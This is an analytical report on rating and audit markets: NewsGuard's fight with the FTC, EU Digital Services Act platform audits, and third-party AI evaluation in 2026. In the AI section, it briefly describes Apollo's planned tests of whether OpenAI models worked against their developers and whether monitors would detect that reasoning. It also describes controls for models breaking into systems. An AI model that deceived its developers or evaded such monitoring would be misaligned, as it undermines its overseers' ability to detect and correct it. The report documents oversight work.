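NewsGuard scores news websites on nine published criteria and sells the results to readers, advertisers and AI developers. A low NewsGuard score can damage an outlet more than a low rating from DoubleVerify or IAS, because it applies to everything the outlet publishes, while those companies mostly rate individual pages.

In November 2024 Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, wrote on X that NewsGuard had "led collusive ad-boycotts" to censor conservative media. In May 2025 the FTC, by then chaired by Ferguson, demanded records of NewsGuard's methods, communications and employees going back to 2018. NewsGuard produced more than 41,000 pages, then asked the FTC to withdraw the demand in January 2026 and sued in February, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*.

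The lawsuit also challenges the Omnicom merger conditions. Their first draft lacked the ban on outside news ratings, according to *A First Amendment Win*, a commentary by the R Street Institute, a think tank that strongly opposes the FTC's actions. Newsmax, a conservative broadcaster with a low NewsGuard score, filed a 14-page comment asking that the conditions cover NewsGuard, and the FTC changed them. The change alone does not prove a political motive, since regulators invite comments to improve their drafts, but it gave a poorly rated outlet a way to cut the rater off from the largest ad buyer.

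The FTC refused to withdraw its demand to NewsGuard and denied that it was retaliating. By January its staff were pursuing only five of the original requests. In April, the day after the WPP settlement, the FTC dropped the demand and told the court that the settlements had "resolved the issues related to NewsGuard". NewsGuard replied that the settlements had made its position worse, because more advertising agencies now faced the same restriction.

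Judge Dabney Friedrich refused to block the FTC's actions while the case continued, because NewsGuard had not shown irreparable harm. NewsGuard appealed, and in October the appeals judges questioned its lawyer about what harm it had suffered (Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*). NewsGuard's co-chief executive, Gordon Crovitz, told MediaPost that "we don't work with the ad agencies signing the consent order". If that is true, NewsGuard seems less likely to have been at the centre of a conspiracy among those agencies, but its claim of harm may be weaker because it had no existing business with them to lose. In 2022, though, Publicis had told its rivals that it could apply NewsGuard's ratings through its own exclusion list.

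### Private collusion or government punishment

On one reading, companies that control half of American ad buying agreed to stop competing on an important part of their service, and lawful publishers with unpopular opinions lost money as a result. On the other, officials disliked private judgements about which news sites are reliable, and used antitrust law to stop agencies from acting on those judgements.

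The emails about blacklists and buying plans would deserve investigation whatever the politics of the publishers involved. The FTC could have a good case against the agencies even if its motives are not pure, but that case would not justify punishing NewsGuard for its opinions.

The choice of targets somewhat supports the second reading. If the harm was that agencies stopped competing on safety, a shared minimum standard on piracy was open to the same objection, yet the FTC left that alone. The FTC could reasonably answer that few advertisers want to appear on pirate sites, so an agreement to avoid them removes little competition, whereas advertisers differ a great deal about opinion sites. But that doesn't explain why WPP can't use its own reliability ratings when it acts independently, and Ferguson's statements before the investigation make it harder to attribute that restriction to caution.

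A similar case also counts against the FTC. In 2025, the FTC demanded documents from Media Matters, a left-leaning group that had published critical reports about ads on X. Judge Sparkle Sooknanan blocked the demand that August, finding that the group would probably prove "retaliatory animus" (MediaPost's *FTC Media Matters Probe Likely Violates 1st Amendment, Judge Says*), and an appeals court left her injunction in place. Her ruling was preliminary, and no court has decided whether the FTC retaliated against NewsGuard.

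The dispute exposed two risks for any standard that many buyers share, including a future one for AI audits. The first is that buyers who meet to define a bad product can easily start deciding together whose products to refuse. GARM was less open to that accusation when it graded risks and left the decision to each advertiser than when it declared some lawful commentary unfit for any advertising. The second is that officials who dislike the results can pressure the people who write the standard, the firms that issue ratings under it, or the buyers who rely on those ratings.

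Both risks grow as more agencies adopt the standard. If six agencies each set their own policy, a publisher rejected by one can still sell to the other five, and a politician who wants to change the outcome has to persuade six companies. A single policy makes vendors easier to compare, but a mistake, a grudge or a threat can then affect the whole market.

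## Audits of large platforms under the EU Digital Services Act

The advertising agencies wrote their own safety standard and then faced antitrust charges over it. The EU instead set duties in law through the Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires the largest platforms to pay for an audit of their compliance every year. This requirement creates demand for auditors, so a platform can't save money by going without one. By the end of 2025, platforms had published 42 of these audits.

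### What Article 37 requires

Article 37 of the DSA requires audits of online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The European Commission decides which services qualify and enforces the law against them. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) counts 25 services that had to be audited in 2025, including Facebook, TikTok, Wikipedia and several porn sites. KPMG, an accounting firm, carries out some of these audits.

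The platform chooses and pays its auditor. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets the detailed rules and makes the platform responsible for checking that the auditor is independent and competent. No public body licenses DSA auditors. Article 37 of the DSA bars the auditor from selling the platform other services related to the audited matters from a year before the audit until a year after it. The fee can't depend on the result, and a firm can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row.

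For each duty, the auditor's conclusion is "positive" if the platform complied, "positive with comments" if it complied but the auditor suggests improvements or has doubts about how the platform measures its own compliance, and "negative" if it did not comply. Each conclusion needs "reasonable assurance", a term from financial auditing for a high but not absolute level of confidence. An auditor who can't reach that level has to explain why.

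A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, so a platform that fails one minor duty gets the same grade as one that fails twenty. This makes the overall opinion almost useless for comparing platforms. Even a platform with an independent 97% chance of passing each of 80 duties has only about a 9% chance of passing them all.

After an audit that isn't fully positive, the platform has a month to adopt a written reply to the auditor's recommendations. It may reject recommendations, but must give reasons and describe any alternative measures. It then publishes the audit and the reply, leaving out confidential passages.

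### Who decides what "timely" means

Many duties in the DSA depend on words such as "timely" and "frequently". The regulation requires platforms to give auditors the benchmarks they use to monitor their own compliance, and auditors base the audit criteria on these benchmarks. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, found that Facebook defines "timely" handling of complaints as 72 hours. Facebook treats a user as "frequently" posting illegal content after seven violations in a year, and the first penalty is a 24-hour block.

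Facebook's auditor, EY, agreed in its contract with Meta that it would not give "opinions of legal interpretation". EY left Meta to define ambiguous terms, and Holznagel found no place where it called a definition inadequate. An auditor may criticise a benchmark, but if the platform meets it, the regulation's preamble steers the auditor towards a "positive with comments" opinion. A platform that meets a lax benchmark can therefore pass more easily than one that sometimes misses a strict one.

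EY's caution is understandable, because accountants aren't judges and readers couldn't compare platforms if each audit firm defined "timely" differently. But readers can't compare platforms now either, because each platform supplies its own definition. Holznagel accepts that bolder auditors would disagree more often, and thinks this would help regulators and platforms work out what the law requires.

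The weakness of this approach is clearest under Article 38, which requires platforms to offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling the user. Campaign groups had complained that Facebook and Instagram offered one but didn't keep it on after users chose it. EY didn't raise the problem in its audits. It had checked for the option without first asking whether the law intends the user's choice to last.

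### The results in 2024 and 2025

The accounting firms EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 audits, according to *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025). EY audited Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Pinterest, Snapchat and Google Search, among others. KPMG audited TikTok and AliExpress, and Deloitte audited LinkedIn and Booking.com. X hired FTI Consulting, which is not an accounting firm.

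| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Services with a published audit | 19 | 23 |
| Overall opinion negative | 16 | 19 |
| Duties rated positive | 72% | 79% |
| Duties rated positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Duties rated negative | 11% | 6% |

Temu and the porn site XNXX had not published their 2025 audits by December 2025. KPMG's percentages exclude the duties on which auditors reached no conclusion.

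KPMG calls the change a steady improvement. Some of the change probably is improvement, because platforms had a year to fix the problems auditors had pointed out. For example, negative conclusions on public archives of advertising fell from roughly 63% to 19%. But the 2025 figures also include four newly audited services, and X had replaced its most critical auditor. Without a fixed test that auditors repeat each year, nobody can tell how much of the change came from better platforms and how much from gentler auditing.

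Wikipedia's results show how unstable the grades are. It was the only service without a negative conclusion in 2024. The next year it had the highest share of negative conclusions, at 23%. Its auditor graded whole articles of the law, and KPMG applied each grade to every duty within the article, so one problem could count several times.

A "negative" can also be milder than it sounds. Google's *DSA Audit Report* (2025) on its app store includes "partial compliance" in this category, even where Google had fixed the fault during the audited year.

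Auditors found that platforms most often failed in their duty to tell people promptly what had happened to their reports of illegal content and how to appeal. The share of negative conclusions on this duty rose from 15% to 43%. Auditors also found that some platforms' published moderation figures did not match their internal data. Checking published figures against internal data may be the most valuable thing auditors do. Zornetta (2026) points out in *Beyond Self-Reporting* that people have long questioned whether platforms' figures are accurate and complete, and that outsiders can't check them without access to the underlying records.

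### A test at Facebook and a test at X

Under Article 16(4), a platform must confirm that it has received a report of illegal content. EY says it tested this at Facebook by inspecting "a submission" and found that the confirmation had gone out automatically and without undue delay. One check may be enough if the software handles every report the same way, but reports can come through different forms, in different languages and from people without accounts. Holznagel notes that EY did not say which of these it had tested.

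If the system behaved less predictably, one successful check would show very little. A platform that failed to send a fifth of its confirmations would still pass a single random check four times out of five. An auditor would need 59 random checks without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate was below 5%. In the 2025 round, auditors found late or missing confirmations at several platforms, so the confirmations were worth testing properly.

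Holznagel suggests the more ambitious method of sending a platform many reports and observing what it does with them. An evaluation of an earlier German law used this approach. If the auditor already knew which of the reported posts were illegal, the method would also test whether the platform's decisions were correct.

FTI had a harder job at X. Article 34 requires platforms to assess "systemic risks", such as the spread of illegal content and harm to elections or children. They must consider how parts of the service affect these risks, including the recommender system (the software that chooses what each user sees), content moderation, advertising and the use of data. Article 35 requires them to reduce the risks.

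FTI looked for X's analysis of each part and found basic gaps. X said it had a separate assessment of the risks from its use of data, but never produced it. X also had a policy of leaving borderline posts up but showing them to fewer people, which it presented purely as a way to reduce risk. FTI expected X to consider that leaving more of these posts up can also create risk. FTI concluded that X had failed both duties, and was the only auditor in the 2024 round to give a negative conclusion on either.

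EY's audit of YouTube took a different approach to Article 34, examining how YouTube scored the probability and severity of each risk. It is unclear whether EY questioned those scores or made its own estimates. FTI also worked mainly from documents, but it compared them with its own view of what a proper assessment would include. It also ran readability tests on X's terms of service and reported the standard it used, so anyone who doubts the result can repeat the test.

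### X changes its auditor

X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk. It argued that the law was still unclear, that the Commission was already investigating the same issues and that the Commission might disagree with FTI. For the next audit, X hired the accounting firm BDO. BDO gave no conclusion on the duties that the Commission was investigating, and its other conclusions were all positive or positive with comments.

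Albert asks whether this amounts to "audit capture". The episode fits the incentive, since X ignored a harsh auditor and then replaced it with a firm whose published policy made a softer report likely. But X may have had other reasons for the change, such as price. Platforms are free to change auditors, and regular changes can protect independence.

All the services except Wikipedia received at least one negative conclusion in 2024, but 16 of those 18 kept their auditor. This suggests that r in the earlier formula, the added chance of losing the client, is small for an ordinary negative finding. It may be much larger for a finding that threatens the core of the business, though X is the only example of that in the first round. Pornhub is a partial counterexample, since FTI has rated it non-compliant on protecting children for the second year in a row, according to *5 Things to Know About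 the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026).

### Duties that auditors left out

BDO was following an industry policy. The European Contact Group, a coalition that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO, says auditors should often withhold a conclusion on duties the Commission is investigating. EY gave no conclusion on 14 of Facebook's duties in 2024, and KPMG gave none on six of TikTok's. Both sets included the main duties on systemic risk and the protection of children.

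The auditors argue that the Commission may have important evidence they haven't seen. Albert suspects they also worry about liability if the Commission later contradicts them. Holznagel finds no legal basis for the policy. EY said that Meta had cooperated fully, so lack of access was not the obstacle. Taken seriously, the auditors' objection would rule out most audits, because a regulator might always know something that an auditor doesn't.

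The regulation, however, requires an auditor with "reasonable doubts" about compliance with a duty to run tests, and those doubts can come from outside warnings. Holznagel thinks a Commission investigation should count as such a warning. An investigation would then be a reason to test more, although the industry treats it as a reason to stop. When Albert wrote in December 2025, the Commission had not formally said whether it accepted the industry's practice.

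Auditors disagreed on how to handle the overall opinion. In 2025, EY gave Facebook and Instagram no overall opinion because of the number of investigations. KPMG reports that X received a negative overall opinion for the same reason, although X had no negative conclusions and the Commission's rules require at least one for a negative overall opinion.

### The audits beside the Commission's own findings

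The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. A platform can avoid a fine by accepting binding commitments to change (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026). Most of the Commission's major actions so far concern duties on which an auditor had reached no conclusion.

| Platform | Duty or problem | Auditor | Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Assessing and reducing systemic risk | FTI, 2024: negative. BDO, 2025: no conclusion | Still investigating in December 2025 |
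| X | Public archive of ads | BDO, 2025: no conclusion | Part of a €120 million fine, December 2025 |
| Facebook and Instagram | Risks from scam ads | EY, 2024: no conclusion on the main risk duties | Preliminary finding of breach, December 2026 |
| Facebook | Reporting illegal content, and complaints | EY, 2024: no conclusion on several of these duties | Accepted Meta's commitments to simplify both |
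| TikTok | Harm from the recommended feed | KPMG, 2024: no conclusion on the main risk duties | Told TikTok to change the feed, November 2026 |
| AliExpress | Illegal, unsafe and counterfeit goods | KPMG, 2024: no conclusion on the main risk duties | €550 million fine |

None of these is a clear case of an auditor passing something that the Commission later found in breach. This is weak evidence that the auditors are reliable, because if they stop giving conclusions whenever the Commission opens an investigation, its decision can hardly ever prove them wrong. In the formula, this policy keeps q, the chance of exposure, close to zero.

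The European Commission opened its investigation of Meta in April 2024 and issued its preliminary finding on scam ads two years and eight months later. Its *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes millions of deceptive ads that people in the EU saw billions of times. Meta's risk assessments had identified the danger, but the Commission found that the danger remained largely unchanged over four annual reports. An auditor with access to Meta's records could have tested the defences against such ads in any of those years. Meta can still contest the finding.

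EY's test at Facebook differed in scope from the Commission's work on illegal content. EY tested the confirmation that users receive after reporting a post, but gave no conclusion on whether the reporting system was easy to find and use. That is closer to what Meta has now agreed to improve, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. The confirmation could work even if many people gave up before sending a report. Because Meta settled, there is no final ruling on whether it broke the law.

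In 2025 no auditor gave a negative conclusion on the two articles that specifically cover recommender systems. A year later the Commission told TikTok to change its "For You" feed because of a "rabbit hole effect", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). Scope also explains this contrast. The two articles require a platform to explain its main ranking factors and offer a feed without profiling, and a platform can do both while still running a harmful feed. The harm falls under the systemic risk duties, on which KPMG had reached no conclusion for TikTok in 2024.

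Even where auditors assessed systemic risk, they usually avoided judging the software. EY, KPMG and Deloitte stated in their 2024 reports that they gave no assurance on the design, operation or monitoring of algorithmic systems. EY explained that algorithms may not work consistently or precisely and may reproduce their programmers' biases, but those are good reasons to test them. The regulation names simulated environments and adversarial testing as ways to do this, though it requires tests only when the auditor has reasonable doubts or considers them necessary.

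The Commission and the auditors have concentrated on different things. By KPMG's count, the Commission's formal requests for information dealt most often with systemic risk, then with recommender systems, while content moderation came sixth. Auditors gave negative conclusions on 43% of platforms' notices about reported content, but on only 5% of their risk assessments and 9% of their measures to reduce risk. An auditor can use dated records to show that a notice was late, but to fail a risk assessment, the auditor has to argue that the client missed something, with no settled standard to rely on.

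This division of labour has some value. The Commission is unlikely to check every platform's notices each year, and by January 2026 its 58 requests for information had led to 15 investigations and one fine. Its regulation describes audits as one of several sources of information. *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks* (Scott, 2025) reports that the Commission and national authorities used the first risk assessments and audits to identify the most common risks across the EU. But an audit regime that works best for checking paperwork gives the public little protection against the harms that Article 34 describes.

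### What has changed in 2026

Some of the 2026 audits had not yet appeared when Scott and Jahangir reviewed the round on 1 December, so there are no reliable totals. The clearest change is in the protection of children, because the Commission published guidelines in July 2025 on what it expects. Most platforms now compare their practices with those guidelines.

Pornhub again refused to verify the age of all its visitors, arguing that checks would drive people to less safe sites and put adults' privacy at risk. FTI rejected this reasoning. Pornhub's argument isn't frivolous, but the guidelines call for age verification where content is high-risk, which gives an auditor a firmer standard than the client's own benchmark. FTI had also failed Pornhub the year before, so the guidelines may have made less difference to FTI than they will to more cautious firms.

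### Who gained business from the law

*Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) predicted that the DSA would lay the foundations for an algorithmic auditing industry. So far most of the money for the required audits has gone to firms that already audited company accounts. They had large staffs and established methods for giving "reasonable assurance". The independence rules also helped them, because auditing a platform's accounts doesn't disqualify a firm from auditing its DSA compliance.

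Many trust and safety vendors have a conflict of interest with the platforms that know them best, their own clients. The Commission's list of services that can compromise an auditor's independence includes outsourced moderation, software development and one-off tests of a moderation system. A vendor that moderates posts for a platform, or has recently tested its classifiers, would therefore be unlikely to qualify as that platform's auditor. These vendors could audit other platforms, but there are few of them. The regulation allows an accounting firm to subcontract technical work to specialists, provided that they are independent too.

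Vendors of moderation software gained fewer customers from the DSA than expected because smaller platforms went to consultants and accounting firms instead. One reason is that the law's requirements mostly concern process. Shulruff and colleagues cite the legal scholar Daphne Keller, who compares these requirements to the rules for bank transactions or factory inspections. Some software vendors responded by building tools that produce transparency reports automatically.

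When Shulruff and colleagues wrote in July 2025, the Commission had not issued a substantial fine. It has since fined X and AliExpress, and these fines may make platforms more willing to pay for software that improves the service itself. The yearly audit requirement alone is unlikely to have this effect, because it applies to the biggest companies, which usually prefer to build their own tools, and because auditors mainly ask them for better documentation.

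The law is also about to create demand for an audit of an AI product. In August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine and Reddit and Roblox as very large platforms, bringing the number of companies with such services to 28, according to Law360's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox ID'd For Extra EU Digital Safeguards*. The first audited period starts four months after designation, and the auditor must finish within a year of that start. OpenAI should therefore receive its first DSA audit of ChatGPT by about December 2027. OpenAI will choose the auditor and, unless the Commission issues more guidance, write some of the benchmarks used in the audit.

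## The market for AI evaluation and assurance in late 2026

Few laws require AI developers to hire outside reviewers, though OpenAI will have to commission an audit of ChatGPT under the EU's Digital Services Act. Most outside reviews of AI companies depend on private contracts and public promises. The developer chooses the reviewer, decides what it may see, and can often remove parts of the reviewer's report.

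Access has improved a great deal in the past year, at least for a few evaluators. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that in December 2025 most evaluators could use a model only as an ordinary customer would. The few who tested a model before its release often had only days, and developers sometimes changed the model during the test. By November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both agreed to let outside researchers examine internal records and question staff.

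### Who sells the checks

| Seller | Source of income | What the seller can see | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-profit evaluators, such as METR | Mainly donors | Anything from the public product to internal records | The evaluator, but the developer can remove confidential material |
| Commercial testing firms, such as Humane Intelligence | Fees from developers or from companies that use AI | Whatever the contract allows | Usually the client |
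| Accounting and certification firms, such as Schellman | Fees from the company under examination | Policies, records and staff within an agreed scope | The firm writes the opinion; the client usually decides who receives it |
| Government institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute | Taxpayers | Unreleased models, if the developer agrees | The government, within its agreement with the developer |
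| Trust and safety vendors, such as TaskUs | Fees from developers | Models and data that the client supplies | Usually the client |

Brundage and colleagues point out that outsiders rarely see the terms of these contracts, so "usually" is an inference from how such work is normally sold.

### METR's work at Anthropic

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, tests what advanced AI models can do and whether they might behave dangerously. It has said that it takes no funding from the leading developers (Curi, 2026, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*). In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic said it can't publish everything about its safety work because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so outsiders read the sensitive material and publish their conclusions (Anthropic, 2026, *An update on independent evaluators*).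 According to Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, the team has six members and Anthropic can't veto their conclusions.

Even without a veto, Anthropic has considerable control over what the public reads. On 5 November METR published a review of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks on the review, interviewing Anthropic staff about fifteen times and studying internal data. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

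Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the review. It removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the removals and to state whether its findings depended on the missing material. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, which is more than the DSA audits usually offer, but they can't check whether METR weighed it correctly.

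The review also shows why access matters. In August Anthropic had reported publicly that AI was speeding up its work a good deal but had not yet doubled its pace. METR read the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered a factor above two plausible. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR calculated from figures in the private report that one indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's public statement was accurate, but a reader could have taken it to mean 1.3. An evaluator with only the public report could not have pointed this out.

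METR's critics doubt that it is independent enough for this job. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those companies' staff. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to step aside.

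Curi reports similar concerns about METR's investigation of a security incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR said he joined after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee has also left to work for METR.

People in the field reply that the field is small and that former developers make good evaluators. Both points are probably true, and it would be hard to staff a team in 2026 with experts who have no friends at an AI company. METR also refuses fees, which removes its most obvious reason to please Anthropic. But its work still depends on access that Anthropic can withdraw.

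### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The most detailed public terms are Apollo's, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes at length. Apollo, which specialises in whether AI systems deceive their developers, will have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. It will look for evidence against four claims:

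- Training did not reward models for working against their developers.
- Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not tried it during use inside OpenAI.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it cannot ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions.

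Under another condition, Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a safety monitor was off for a week during training. Apollo can report this if the logs show the gap. Otherwise it needs OpenAI's confirmation, and if OpenAI declines, Apollo may report only that OpenAI declined and how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from the publication of rumors, but it also makes staff interviews less useful for finding problems that left no record.

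METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI selected the run, but METR sets its own priorities within it. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers but will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this resembles ordinary contract work more than an outside check.

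In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match Anthropic's pledge of employee-level access. Mowshowitz welcomes the four agreements but argues that they fall short of that promise, because each assessor gets access only to what its own project needs. He also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable. Even so, OpenAI's assessors can now ask for training data and the model's written reasoning, which evaluators rarely saw a year earlier.

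### Firms that charge for testing

Most companies that want an AI system checked are insurers, carmakers and banks that have built something on a developer's model, rather than developers like OpenAI. They hire commercial firms, which often have to invent the test. Rumman Chowdhury, the head of Humane Intelligence, describes a carmaker worried that its AI navigation assistant would distract drivers. No standard test for this existed, so her firm worked with the carmaker to design one. In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, she says that "a hundred percent of the time" she helps clients define what "good" means. Fathom is an American non-profit that promotes independent checks of AI.

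Shea Brown, whose company BABL AI audits AI systems, calls the field "the Wild West". A test designed for one carmaker's assistant may suit it far better than a general test, but it also gives the carmaker a say in the standard it has to meet, and its results can't be compared with another firm's. Facebook had a similar say when it defined "timely" for its DSA auditor.

Some larger contractors test AI too. Eric Syphard, the head of AI at the defence contractor Booz Allen, told Curi that many evaluations measure only performance. They leave out, for example, how often a model writes code with security holes or how much its answers vary.

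Accounting and certification firms know how to check whether a company follows its own procedures and how to take responsibility for a written opinion, but they often have less experience of how AI models fail. The companies they assess also pay them. Patrick Sullivan of the certification firm A-LIGN concedes that this "pay-for-play" will always raise doubts about impartiality, and he wants accreditation bodies to supervise firms like his. But the Media Rating Council's audits of bot detection showed that accreditation helps buyers only if it covers the product and the question they care about.

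Trust and safety vendors have also entered this market. TaskUs tests clients' language models alongside its moderation and data work. Accenture, once the largest supplier of Facebook's moderators, is now one of Anthropic's evaluators, along with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit. Under Anthropic's criteria, an evaluator should not own shares in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic's fees, but the two have had a partnership since December 2025 to bring Anthropic's models to large businesses. An unfavourable report could therefore hurt Accenture's own sales.

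### Government testing

The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test some models before release. They don't charge developers, but they depend on developers for access. Newsday reported that an order President Trump signed in June 2026 allows the federal government, if the developer agrees, to examine the most advanced systems for national security risks for up to a month before release.

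The government kept the framework behind that order confidential. In the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of AI policy advocates asked Trump in September to publish it. Secrecy is sensible for a test whose details could help someone attack a power grid. But a hospital or an insurer can't rely on a test without knowing what the testers looked for or what they found. These reviews may make models safer without giving anyone outside the government much assurance.

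### Developers that buy evaluation companies

OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it was buying Promptfoo, a start-up whose open-source software tests AI applications for security weaknesses. In 2025, Anthropic had hired the founders and much of the staff of Humanloop, which sold evaluation software. Promptfoo and Humanloop mainly supplied tools that clients used on their own products, so neither deal removed an independent auditor from the market. But a business that uses Promptfoo to compare OpenAI's models with a competitor's now depends on a tool that OpenAI owns.

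OpenAI's interest in Goodfire was a bigger threat to independence. According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined because it thought it could do more good on its own. Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's four assessors. The refusal is some evidence that Goodfire values its independence, but an evaluator whose owners might one day sell to the company it examines has a reason to stay on good terms with that company, even if it never receives an offer.

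### The White House accord

The largest new source of demand is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page document that Trump and the heads of six companies signed on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control that the companies promised to set up.

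1. Controls inside the company monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other computer systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them.

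The design resembles corporate accounting, where internal and external auditors both report to a board committee. But the accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

It also had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. They agreed to form the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for the controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, they will also "aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by then.

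A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor. The auditor has no deadline for finishing any work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, and a company that misses a deadline faces no penalty, according to Faisal (2026) in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. Oddly, the companies will hire their auditors a month before they have to settle the standards that the auditors will presumably check them against, and each company will write its own standards.

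The accord also doesn't define who counts as independent. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, notes that the accord has no rules on auditors' qualifications or conflicts of interest. A company could hire a firm that helped design its controls, agree on a narrow scope and still claim to have kept its promise. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from a rule that only accredited firms qualify. But her description of the gap is accurate, and non-profit evaluators that don't sell accredited services would also have reason to want it closed.

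OpenAI says its agreements with the four assessors fulfill its commitments under the accord. That may be fair, since Apollo will test whether OpenAI's monitoring would catch a misbehaving model. But Apollo's project lasts four months and covers one group of risks, while the accord's controls also cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Readers told that OpenAI "has an external auditor" would need to know which controls the auditor has examined.

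### Duties in the EU, California and New York

Legal duties are firmer than the accord, but they mostly require disclosure. The EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models, and most large developers have signed a 2025 code of practice that shows how to comply with it, though Meta refused. Under the code, a developer of the most capable models should have qualified independent evaluators test them. It can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it has searched for qualified evaluators and found none, so a shortage of evaluators excuses developers from independent testing.

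The AI Act also requires a "conformity assessment" before companies sell AI for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants. For most of these uses, the Act lets the provider carry out the assessment itself, which limits the market for outside assessors.

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and to report serious incidents. They must describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but the law doesn't require them to hire an auditor. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar. Both laws could still help assurance firms indirectly, because outsiders can check the promises a company publishes and prosecutors can enforce them.

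Brundage and colleagues compared what these rules cover. The EU code fully covers deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems and information security. The two state laws fully cover only information security and partly cover misuse and unintended behaviour. The EU code only partly covers harms that develop between people and AI, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, and the state laws do not cover them. An audit that checked only what the state laws cover would therefore miss some of the harms that users are most likely to notice.

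### New York City's bias audits

A mandate can also fail to create much demand. Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission a bias audit every year and publish a summary. The auditor must be independent, with no role in developing the tool and no financial interest in the employer or the tool's supplier.

In the main calculation, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the rate of the group selected most often. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the women's "impact ratio" is 30/40, or 0.75. American employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The city's law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply, although it would risk a discrimination lawsuit.

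*Null Compliance* (Lucas Wright and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for these audits and found 18, along with 13 of the required notices to job applicants. The other 373 employers didn't necessarily break the law, which applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces a person's judgement. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool does, so an outsider can't tell whether an employer that posts nothing uses no such tool, has decided that its tool is exempt, or is ignoring the law. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may be fair, but employers with worse results also had a strong reason to conclude that the law didn't apply to them.

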